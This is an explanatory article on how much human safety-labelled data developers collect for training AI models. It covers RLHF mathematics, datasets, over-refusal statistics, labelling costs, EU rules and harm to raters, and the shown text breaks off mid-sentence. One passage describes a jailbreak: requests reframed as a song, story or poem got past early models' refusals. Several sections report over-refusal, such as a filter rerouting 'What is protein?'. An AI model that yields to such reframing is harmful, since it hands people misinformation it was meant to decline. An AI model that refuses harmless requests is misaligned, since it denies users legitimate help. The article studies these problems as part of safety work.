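# How Much Human Safety-Labelled Data to Collect When Training AI Models

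## What safety labels are and how a model is trained on them

A safety label is a human judgement that a developer uses to train or test safe behaviour in an AI model. It may be a written answer to a risky request, a choice between two answers, or a tag that names the kind of harm in a piece of text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need these labels because of how their training begins. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to continue documents, mostly from the web, which are not marked to show which requests a chatbot should refuse. Developers then pay raters, usually through outside data companies, to provide safety labels for further training.

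Models now generate much of the training data, but developers still pay people for their judgements. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with those models), paid workers on data platforms select preferred answers, evaluate safety, and carry out adversarial testing.

### Four kinds of label

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an example answer that a person wrote or approved. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's open chat model of that year, includes one in which a rater wrote both the prompt and the answer. The prompt asks for a brutal "roast" with swearing. The answer declines, suggests constructive feedback instead, and mentions that there are other ways to get a laugh. Meta instructed raters to think of a prompt that might draw out unsafe behaviour, then write the answer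 the model should give. That answer was supposed to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risk, and add further information where possible.

For a comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or in safety work the safer one. Touvron and colleagues show two answers to a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, and a later version declined and explained why. A rater who saw both would pick the refusal. Comparing answers is quicker than writing them, and Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a main reason comparisons work so well is that it is easy to tell a good answer from a bad one.

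The chosen answer may still be bad, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative. In Meta's safety comparisons, one answer was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. So in about four pairs out of five, the rater's choice did not distinguish a safe answer from an unsafe one. Meta left out any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

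Harm-category labels sort text by the kind of risk in it. Meta's raters sorted their prompts into three broad categories: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice. A request for advice on which shares to buy for a pension would go in the third. Some labels of this type describe the model's answer instead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions a dataset used for a test called SORRY-Bench, in which people marked whether each of 2,640 model answers to unsafe prompts refused or fulfilled the request.

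Red-team data come from people who try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a tester asks for a guide to convince people that the moon landing was faked, and the model declines. The tester asks for the same thing as a song, and the model writes it. The tester then saves the dialogue, marks its topic as misinformation and grades the risk as low. Meta's red-team members recorded risk areas in this way and graded risk on a five-point scale. One of them reported that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got past the early models' refusals.

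These kinds of label overlap. Meta reused its red-team dialogues for fine-tuning and for training on feedback, so a single prompt could have a category, a written answer and a pair of model answers to compare. Developers therefore do not always count the same thing when they report totals.

### From labels to a trained model

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on demonstrations. The model predicts the rater's answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make that answer more likely. Touvron and colleagues at Meta counted errors only on the answer, not on the prompt, so the model learned to respond to attacks without practising writing them. Raters vary in skill, and the model learns to imitate their careless answers as well as their good ones. The team also found quite early that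 the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average rater's, and moved its effort to comparisons.

Comparisons need an intermediate step, because a choice between two texts doesn't give the model a text to imitate. The developer replaces a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The developer then trains this reward model on the raters' choices, so that it gives higher scores to the sort of answer they prefer. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict.

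The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert sets out, it gives each answer a hidden strength p and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the first term, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the refusal of the scam email a score of 1.5 and the email itself −0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the refusal is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 1/1.135, or about 88%. Scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same result, because only the difference counts.

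The developer fits the scores by minimising a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picked the refusal and 2.13 if the rater picked the email. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus that probability, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A comparison that the reward model already predicts well therefore changes the model very little, which is one reason to expect later labels to teach it less than earlier ones.

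Each comparison also carries at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible outcomes. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this limit to calculate how many comparisons a ranking takes. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and the base-2 logarithm of 24 is about 4.6, so no method can guarantee to sort them with fewer than five comparisons. A comparison usually provides less than one bit. If the reward model already predicts the choice with 88% confidence, and that confidence is justified, the rater's answer resolves about 0.53 bits on average, part of which is noise in the rater's judgement.

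A finer scale can carry more information, up to three bits with eight grades of preference. Lambert notes, however, that Anthropic's early work collected eight grades and then reduced them to a binary choice for training. Meta used some of the extra detail in training. Its raters marked each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure", and its loss function required a larger gap in scores when the rater saw a larger difference in quality.

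Developers check the result by measuring reward-model accuracy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines this as the probability, over test pairs, that the learned reward ranks two answers in the same order as the target reward. In practice, developers use raters' choices on comparisons held back from training in place of the target reward, and random guessing scores 50%. Meta's safety reward model scored 64.5% on its own safety test set. Many of its errors were on pairs where raters saw little difference. It was right on 94.3% of pairs where raters had called one answer significantly better, and on 55.3% of pairs where they had called one negligibly better or were unsure.

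Then comes the optimisation. The model writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the answers with high scores. In the simplest version, rejection sampling, the developer draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model directly on the scores, and the whole sequence from comparisons to optimised model has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual objective is

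average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a model that chases its score too hard will find answers that score well and read badly.

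A reward model can score far more answers than any team of raters could read, so a developer can use a limited number of comparisons to train a model on many answers. Those comparisons become outdated as training changes the model, because its answers become less like the ones the raters compared. Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly. They collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of tuning. The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends partly on the number of rounds.

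Developers have since added a good deal to this classic three-step process. Some methods train on the comparisons without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, which include both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

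### Separate safety classifiers

Safety labels are also used to train safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users send in, what the main model sends back, or both, and block or reroute anything they flag. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to sort text into hazard categories such as types of crime, defamation and privacy violation. OpenAI's 2026 account of the Astra model describes layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. Developers choose how to balance these layers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a single underlying model under two names, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the version open to everyone.

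Classifiers also make mistakes. In June 2026, a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and a safety filter passed the question to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

### Why safety needs two error rates

The protein question is an example of one of the two errors that safety training has to limit. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names a measure for each. The violation rate is the share of test prompts for which the model's answer breaks the safety policy. The false refusal rate, which other papers call over-refusal, is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

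Counting violations and false refusals requires a definition of each. For Llama 2, three raters graded each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it one of the two lowest grades. A refusal counted as false only if the model refused because of a mistaken safety concern, so saying it could not join a video call did not count.

The choice of test prompts matters as much. Few everyday questions look dangerous, so almost any model will have a false refusal rate close to zero on them. Developers therefore write borderline prompts, which are harmless but look harmful. One of Meta's examples is a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. Touvron and colleagues found that false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts and much more frequent on a borderline set.

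Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a chatbot's safety because answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are not equally serious mistakes, and the two kinds of request are not equally common. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a model that answers every prompt handles 99% of them correctly. So does a model that refuses all 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. But the first model's violation rate, the share of harmful requests it answers, is 100%, while the second's is zero. The violation rate is not enough by itself either, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on it and is useless.

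The two rates also tend to move in opposite directions. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of generated safety tests, found a rank correlation of 0.836 across models between safety scores and refusals of harmless borderline questions. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but gave a substantive answer to only 78–84% of the harmless questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to repeated examples of refusing harmful prompts, which also make the model more likely to refuse anything it represents similarly, including harmless prompts with alarming words.

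A developer can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. Llama 3's developers added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the safety data, to teach the model to distinguish them from unsafe requests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that it handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer needless refusals. A developer therefore has to pay for labels on both requests the model should refuse and borderline requests it should answer, and the number of refusals alone is of little use in predicting how the model will behave.

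### The learning curve and the question of price

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of examples in its training set. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, define its height at n examples as the expected error of a model trained on a random set of that size:

C(n) = E[error after training on n examples]

A developer can only estimate that average, by training on several random samples at each of a few sizes, testing every model on examples kept out of training, and averaging the errors at each size. A different graph, which plots error against the number of passes over a fixed dataset, often has the same name. That graph can flatten even when new labels would still help, so it can't be used to decide how many to collect.

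Most learning curves improve steadily with diminishing returns, although Yan and colleagues found significant departures from that pattern in about 14% of the curves in their database of classification tasks. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) distinguishes two stopping points that result from diminishing returns. The saturation point is where the curve comes within a small margin of its final level, and the utility-based stopping point is where another example costs more than the improvement is worth. A developer who pays for each label cares about the utility-based point, which normally comes before saturation.

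So the question for a safety dataset is this: at what point is the next label no longer worth its price? With n labels in hand, a price of p per label, and a value v on each percentage point of error removed, another batch of k labels is worth buying as long as

v × (C(n) − C(n + k)) > k × p

For safety labels, C has to combine the violation rate and the false refusal rate, with weights that the developer chooses. Its value also depends on how the batch divides between harmful and borderline prompts. The vendor's invoice gives the price, but the developer has to forecast C(n + k) before the labels exist and judge how much harm a violation does in order to set v.

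## How much data developers have collected, and how they decided

Published collections of safety data range from 1,000 examples to more than a million comparisons, partly because researchers count different things. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists BeaverTails, a public dataset from Peking University, as 334,000 question–answer pairs with human safety labels. The dataset's original paper, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reports 333,963 labels but only 99,734 different pairs, because more than three raters on average labelled each pair. All the pairs came from 16,851 prompts.

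The BeaverTails raters also ranked the answers to each prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness, which gave 361,903 comparisons on each measure. Ranking three answers produces three comparisons, so the number of comparisons can be much larger than the number of rankings. Comparisons also outnumber conversations in Anthropic's public data, in which Touvron and colleagues count 122,387 helpful and 43,966 harmless comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about four comparisons in a typical conversation, so the harmless set comes from roughly 11,000 conversations.

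Models have also taken over part of the labelling. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 suggest a label and give reasons before a rater decided. WildJailbreak is mostly synthetic. Its developers took jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) from real users' chats and used them to create 262,000 prompts with answers. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used one model to write all the answers and another to score them, though people wrote some of the prompts.

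| Collection | Year | Type of data | Size | Human labels? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful | 2022 | Comparisons | 122,387 | Yes | Reward model |
| Anthropic, harmless | 2022 | Comparisons | 43,966 | Yes | Reward model |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Demonstrations | 27,540 | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Comparisons, safety and helpfulness together | 1,418,091 | Yes | Two reward models |
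| BeaverTails | 2023 | Harm categories | 333,963 labels on 99,734 pairs | Yes | Safety classifiers, RLHF research |
| WildJailbreak | 2024 | Prompts with answers | 262,000 | Mostly no | Supervised fine-tuning |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2025 | Harm categories and severity; comparisons | 265,000 labelled answers; 166,800 comparisons | Yes, with GPT-4's help | Safety classifiers, RLHF research |
| STAR-1 | 2025 | Prompts with reasoning and answers | 1,000 | No | Fine-tuning reasoning models |

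### Anthropic's three rounds

Anthropic gathered its comparisons in three rounds. In the first, raters talked to an early model and made about 44,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless comparisons. In the second, a reward model trained on the first round picked the best of several answers (usually 16) to show raters, who added 52,000 helpful and 2,000 harmless comparisons. The third round used models trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks. This round produced 22,000 helpful comparisons and no harmless ones.

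Nearly all the harmless comparisons therefore involved the earliest model, leaving only about 2,000 from which the final reward model could learn how later models went wrong.

Bai and colleagues did not filter raters by how often they agreed with the researchers. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one. They regretted asking raters who attacked the model to pick the more harmful of two answers, which pushed each conversation further in a bad direction. The team believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have raters pick the better answer. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem.

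### How Meta chose the size of the Llama 2 collection

Llama 2 is the best-documented case, because Touvron and colleagues report the size of every batch of comparisons and explain several of their decisions. They began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, but much of the outside data they tried lacked variety and quality. They set aside millions of those examples and collected several thousand of their own through vendors, which notably improved the results. They judged that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough and stopped at 27,540, which appears to cover both helpfulness and safety.

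The team also took 180 examples and compared the raters' answers with the model's own. The model's were often about as good, which persuaded the team to put more of its effort into collecting comparisons between answers. The team does not say whether it ran this check before or after it stopped collecting written answers, so the check may have prompted that decision or only confirmed it. Either way, the result suggests that developers can stop paying for written answers once the model writes as well as the raters.

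A sample of 180 is large enough for a rough judgement of that kind. If the model matched the rater in half the cases, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points. But a rare type of dangerous request might not appear in the sample, so the check provides little evidence about how the model handles such requests.

For safety, the team collected only a few thousand demonstrations before switching to having raters choose between two answers. Many on the team had at first preferred demonstrations, because each one gives the model more to learn from than a choice does. They came to see that a model that imitates raters can write only as well as the best of them, whereas people can recognise a better answer than they could have written.

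Meta then collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta added raters and the raters got faster. More than half of the total came from the last four batches. The published figures for each batch combine safety and helpfulness comparisons, but in a later experiment on the amount of safety data, the full set held about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples. This suggests that roughly a tenth of the collection concerned safety.

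The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models, which was 18% of the first batch and 0.4% of the last. It retrained the reward models as the collection grew and tracked their accuracy. Other developers can use this as a second rule, buying data in batches for as long as the held-out score improves. The test set has to be large enough to detect the improvement. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 65%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a one-point gain from one week to the next could easily be noise. Pooling the test sets from several batches reduces the margin of error.

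Meta stopped at 1.4 million comparisons while accuracy on held-out data was still rising, so that figure does not mark the point where more comparisons stopped helping. Touvron and colleagues do not explain why collection ended. Money, the terms of a vendor contract or a release date could each have decided it.

Meta trained five successive versions of the model with human feedback, so some of the comparisons it bought later only replaced ones that had gone out of date. Raters compared answers from the newest version and the one before it, so Meta could also use the same labels to tell whether the model had got better or worse.

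As the model improved over the 14 weeks, raters more often found the two answers about equally good. Meta also asked for harder prompts and longer dialogues, and the average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008.

### When checking capacity or an earlier paper sets the number

More than 28 raters labelled data for the PKU-SafeRLHF project, and a separate team inspected about 10% of the labels. Late in the project, Ji and colleagues found that the inspection team had become the main bottleneck. They could not easily enlarge the team because each inspector needed frequent contact with the researchers.

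The researchers first used GPT-4 to check 20% of each batch, and they returned the whole batch to the raters if the pass rate was below 80%. Human inspectors then sampled 10% of what remained and required at least 85% to pass, after which the researchers did a final check themselves. Under a system like this, the size of the dataset depends on how many labels the team can verify, however many the raters can produce.

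Wang and colleagues built STAR-1 by filtering 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 existing sources. Removing duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answered each one. GPT-4o scored the answers on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning, and 2,368 got full marks on all three. The team then discarded more than half of these, mostly from over-represented sources and harm categories, to reach exactly 1,000.

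Wang and colleagues set a small target, citing earlier studies in which small, carefully chosen datasets had improved models' reasoning. They expected the same to hold for safety. Their fine-tuned models became much safer on four benchmarks, so 1,000 examples were enough for those tests. This does not show whether 500 would have done as well, or whether all 2,368 would have done better.

Li and colleagues also drew on a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that false refusals increase when a developer trains on more than about 2,000 safety examples. Li and colleagues' dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half borderline prompts. Models wrote the borderline prompts, and the human work consisted of one experienced rater checking 200 of them, of which 91% passed.

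The right number of labels depends on the labels themselves and on the model, so copying another developer's number is risky as a final answer, though it is easy and may be a sensible place to start. Meta found that labels from different vendors led to markedly different performance, and that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety. Two developers who buy the same number of labels could therefore end up with quite different violation rates.

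### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists paid raters' tasks, but the list doesn't help a reader decide how many labels to buy.

Developers of open models publish more numbers, but these are mostly counts of training examples, and the human share is unclear. *Tülu 3*, the project behind one family of open models, used 939,344 examples for supervised fine-tuning, according to *CausalMix* (2026). The safety examples came from three datasets, CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The training portion of WildGuardMix has 86,759 items, a mixture of synthetic prompts, real users' chats and existing text by human annotators, according to *WildGuard* (2024). Some human judgement therefore went into Tülu 3's safety training, but we can't tell how much from the total.

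Two more recent reports also leave unclear how much human safety-labelled data the developers collected. *Olmo 3* (2025), on another family of open models, names the datasets for each stage of post-training, so others can inspect them, and explains that they include synthetic examples with long reasoning. It does not give a count of human safety labels. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese-language models, reports 28,437 preference pairs, of which 71% fall under "harmless" and 29% under "harmful". That breakdown does not show who, or what, chose the better answer in each pair.

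Reusing datasets makes the human share even harder to trace. The main training mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) contains 5,000 safety prompts, about two-thirds from WildJailbreak and one-third from PKU-SafeRLHF. Models then wrote new answers to them. PKU-SafeRLHF contains a great deal of human judgement about answers, but a developer who takes only the prompts keeps very little of it, and models wrote 77.6% of those prompts. A dataset's reputation for human labelling is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on part of it learned from human labels.

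### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act regulates the quantity of data only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk.

Article 10, on data governance, requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the availability, quantity and suitability of the datasets it needs, but sets no minimum number. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. Suppose a company built a hiring tool for Poland and trained it partly on Anthropic's 166,000 comparisons, most of which came from raters in the United States. The number of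 comparisons would not satisfy Article 10 by itself, because the company would also have to consider whether those judgements suit Polish applicants and employers.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives the Omnibus's date of entry into force as 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

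## What a safety label costs

Published prices for one human label run from about 10 cents to about $100, partly because the work differs. A rater can choose between two short answers in seconds, while an expert may spend an hour on one item. The prices also differ in what they include. Some cover only the rater's pay, others add supervision and premises, and most leave out the developer's own staff.

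### The parts of the price

Spam labels are cheap because the message already exists, it is usually short, and the rater answers one question about it. Labelling a photo as a cat or a dog is much the same. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Google Cloud charged $90 to $129 for raters to classify 1,000 texts of 50 words each, or about 11 cents per text.

Somebody has to write or find a prompt for each safety comparison. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming project, participants spent about as long attacking models (1,614 hours) as annotating the results (1,622 hours). A developer can save the time spent on attacks by reusing public prompts, but these may miss the weaknesses of its newest model.

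The two answers cost very little because a model writes them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) produced synthetic examples for 1 to 2 cents each, including two answers and 32 votes from a model acting as judge. They used fairly small open models. A larger model would cost more, but the answers would still usually be a small part of the total cost.

Reading and judging take much longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that raters took an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, and the researchers could build an average of 10.4 training pairs from their marks instead of one. Once a rater has read a text, answering further questions about it takes little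 extra time, but ten pairs from one reading are less useful than ten independent judgements.

Many projects pay several raters to judge the same item. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the cost of human labelling at ¥6.3 a pair, a little under $1, with three raters on each pair, or about 30 cents per judgement. By contrast, one label is often enough for whether a photo shows a cat, because people rarely disagree about that.

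Safety raters also have to learn the developer's policy, including how it treats fiction, medical questions and dozens of other special cases. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues employed 70 full-time raters, each of whom had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The team then rechecked at least 10% of the data, and two researchers had to inspect a batch before rejecting it. A newer expense is checking that a person did the work. Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI, makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (undated).

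The last part of the cost is management. Lambert describes a small contract for comparisons that costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the vendor settle the instructions. Vendors often discount those first batches, so the price of a pilot can understate the price of later ones.

A simple formula puts most of these parts together:

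price per usable label = (a + k × t × w × (1 + c)) / u

Here a is the cost of the prompt and answers, k is the number of raters, t is the number of hours each rater takes, and w is the hourly price. c is the share of judgements that someone checks, and u is the share of labels fit to use.

If the prompts are free and each judgement takes 419 seconds, one judgement costs $1.45 at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama in 2021, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. A label based on three judgements costs $4.36. Checking a tenth of the judgements raises that to $4.80, and discarding one label in five raises the cost of each label kept to $6.00. At $111 an hour, the average pay that Mercor advertises to its experts according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, the same label would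 cost about $53 before Mercor's fee.

### What the published prices include

Lambert puts the cost of human preference data in 2026 at about $1 or more per item, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than 1 cent for a label from a leading model. The $6 in the example above falls within the human range. These prices don't show how well the cheaper labels work.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure, an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair, with raters taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. The prompts and answers were free because they came from public data. Models had already checked many of the answers, and some of the paper's authors labelled without pay. The team also gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little controversy. Safety judgements are often subjective and controversial, so a developer shouldn't budget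 on this price without a trial.

At the other end, Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that 600 expert annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost about $60,000, or $100 each. They don't explain how they arrived at that rate.

According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid most of its red-team raters $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and at least $60,000 for all 38,961 conversations, or about $1.54 each. A typical conversation had about four comparisons, so each comparison cost less than 40 cents. Banerjee and colleagues' human price of $1.30 per sample is an estimate from the same $60,000, so it is not independent evidence.

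| Source | Price | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 per pair | Judging existing pairs, with help from models | Prompts, answers, the authors' unpaid work |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 per comparison | Reading 304 words at Google Cloud's list price | Training the raters |
| Ganguli and colleagues | At least $1.54 per conversation | Writing attacks and choosing between answers | Engineering, training and running the models |
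| Lambert | $1 to over $10 per item | Human preference data in 2026 | No breakdown given |
| Zhu and Kang | About $100 per annotation | Expert work on database queries | No breakdown given |

The thousandfold price gap between the first row and the last comes mostly from how long each label takes. If Skywork's cheapest labels were also its quickest, it paid 10 cents for 10 seconds of work, or $36 an hour. A $100 annotation could come from an expert who charges $100 an hour and spends an hour on it. That expert would take 360 times as long per label but charge less than three times as much per hour. A developer who wants a realistic quote should therefore time a few raters on its own prompts before negotiating the hourly rate.

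### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang argue that human data probably costs more than the computing used to train leading models. They compared the estimated combined 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the estimated computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

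Neither total matches what developers spent. The computing total covers only the final training runs and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Adding the earlier experiments would make the two totals equal if those experiments used a little over twice as much computing as the final runs. The labelling total includes anything the labelling companies earned from other customers, and it leaves out raters whom developers manage themselves. Google was already managing its own raters, according to Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*.

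Their two case studies depend heavily on the assumed price of $100 per sample. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples. Paying people $100 to label each sample would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs. For SkyRL-SQL, the computing cost $360 and the annotations an estimated $60,000.

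Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computing in both cases even if the assumed price per label were ten times too high. For simpler work, the assumed price could be too high by more than that. Labels and computing would cost the same at $3.57 per label for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. At $1 per label, the MiniMax data would cost $140,000, well below its computing bill, but the SkyRL data would still cost more than its computing.

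So the claim is plausible for expert annotations used in a small training run, but much weaker for ordinary safety comparisons. When Llama 3.1 was recent, Interconnects took the opposite view, arguing that developers could spend more than $10 million on human data and still regard it as cheap next to their spending on chips. Both can be right, because the claim compares labels with the final training runs, while Interconnects compares them with a company's much larger spending on hardware.

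### Costs particular to safety

Some safety judgements need an expert. An ordinary rater can tell that an answer gives instructions for growing a pathogen or code for attacking a computer system, but may not know whether either would work. Doctors' pay is a rough guide to what a biologist might charge. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, according to Dagens PS, while simple AI-training tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply.

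Advertised rates vary widely even for similar work. On 4 December 2026, the job tracker AITraining.jobs found rates for experts in law, medicine and finance of $24 an hour at one company and $300 at another (*The AI Training Rate Card*). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Actual pay can be far lower than advertised rates. Dagens PS mentions raters who say they earn around €3 an hour in a market where one company advertised €26.

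Secure handling adds to the cost. *Safe RLHF* (2023) released its red-team prompts but warned that someone could use the data to train a harmful model by reversing the objective. If the data include working attack code or details of a pathogen, a developer has good reason to vet the raters, restrict where they can open the files and log who does, which rules out the cheapest crowdwork platforms.

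The law also limits what a developer can collect. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the United States, so a company cannot simply buy a labelled set of them. In February 2022, Sama began a pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each, and a billing document seen by Perrigo classed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in that category, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the images.

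### Harm to raters

OpenAI signed its three main contracts with Sama in late 2021. They were worth about $200,000 in total and covered labelling text descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic content, which became part of ChatGPT. About three dozen workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Perrigo, who saw payslips and interviewed four of them. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 rate it charged also covered premises, benefits and supervisors.

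All four workers described mental scars from the work. One had recurring visions after reading an account of a sexual act with an animal in front of a child. The workers said counselling sessions were rare because of pressure to get through more text. Sama said therapists were available at any time.

A slower pace that gives raters time to recover can more than double the price of a label. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which comes to 45 to 75 cents a passage at $12.50 an hour. Sama said the target was 70, which comes to $1.61 a passage.

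To protect raters in Anthropic's red-team project, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed specialists and then let raters choose their own topics when attacking the model. A smaller group who reviewed other people's conversations earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, could preview and skip conversations, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. These reviewers' average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is encouraging, but it comes from 49 survey responses by 15 people, and raters who can't choose their material might react very differently.

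Sama cancelled its OpenAI work in February 2022, eight months early, and most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects. It later stopped moderating social media posts but continued to label AI data for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). By November Sama was liquidating, which it blamed on lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

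The best-known lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, which exposed workers to similar material. In an ongoing case, former moderators in Kenya are seeking $1.6 billion from Meta and Sama. A court sided with 187 of them on a procedural point and ordered a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination, according to allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*. The price of a label doesn't reflect any of this, but the vendor, the developer and above all the raters can suffer the consequences.

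### Fixed and marginal costs

A developer has to write a policy, turn it into guidelines and build the labelling software before the first label arrives. These costs are fixed, meaning that they stay roughly the same however many labels follow. The marginal cost is what one more label adds. With fixed costs F, marginal cost m and n labels,

average price = F / n + m

Ganguli and colleagues say that engineering, model training and running the models raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold, from $60,000 to $600,000 or more. If the extra $540,000 were all fixed, the average price would fall like this:

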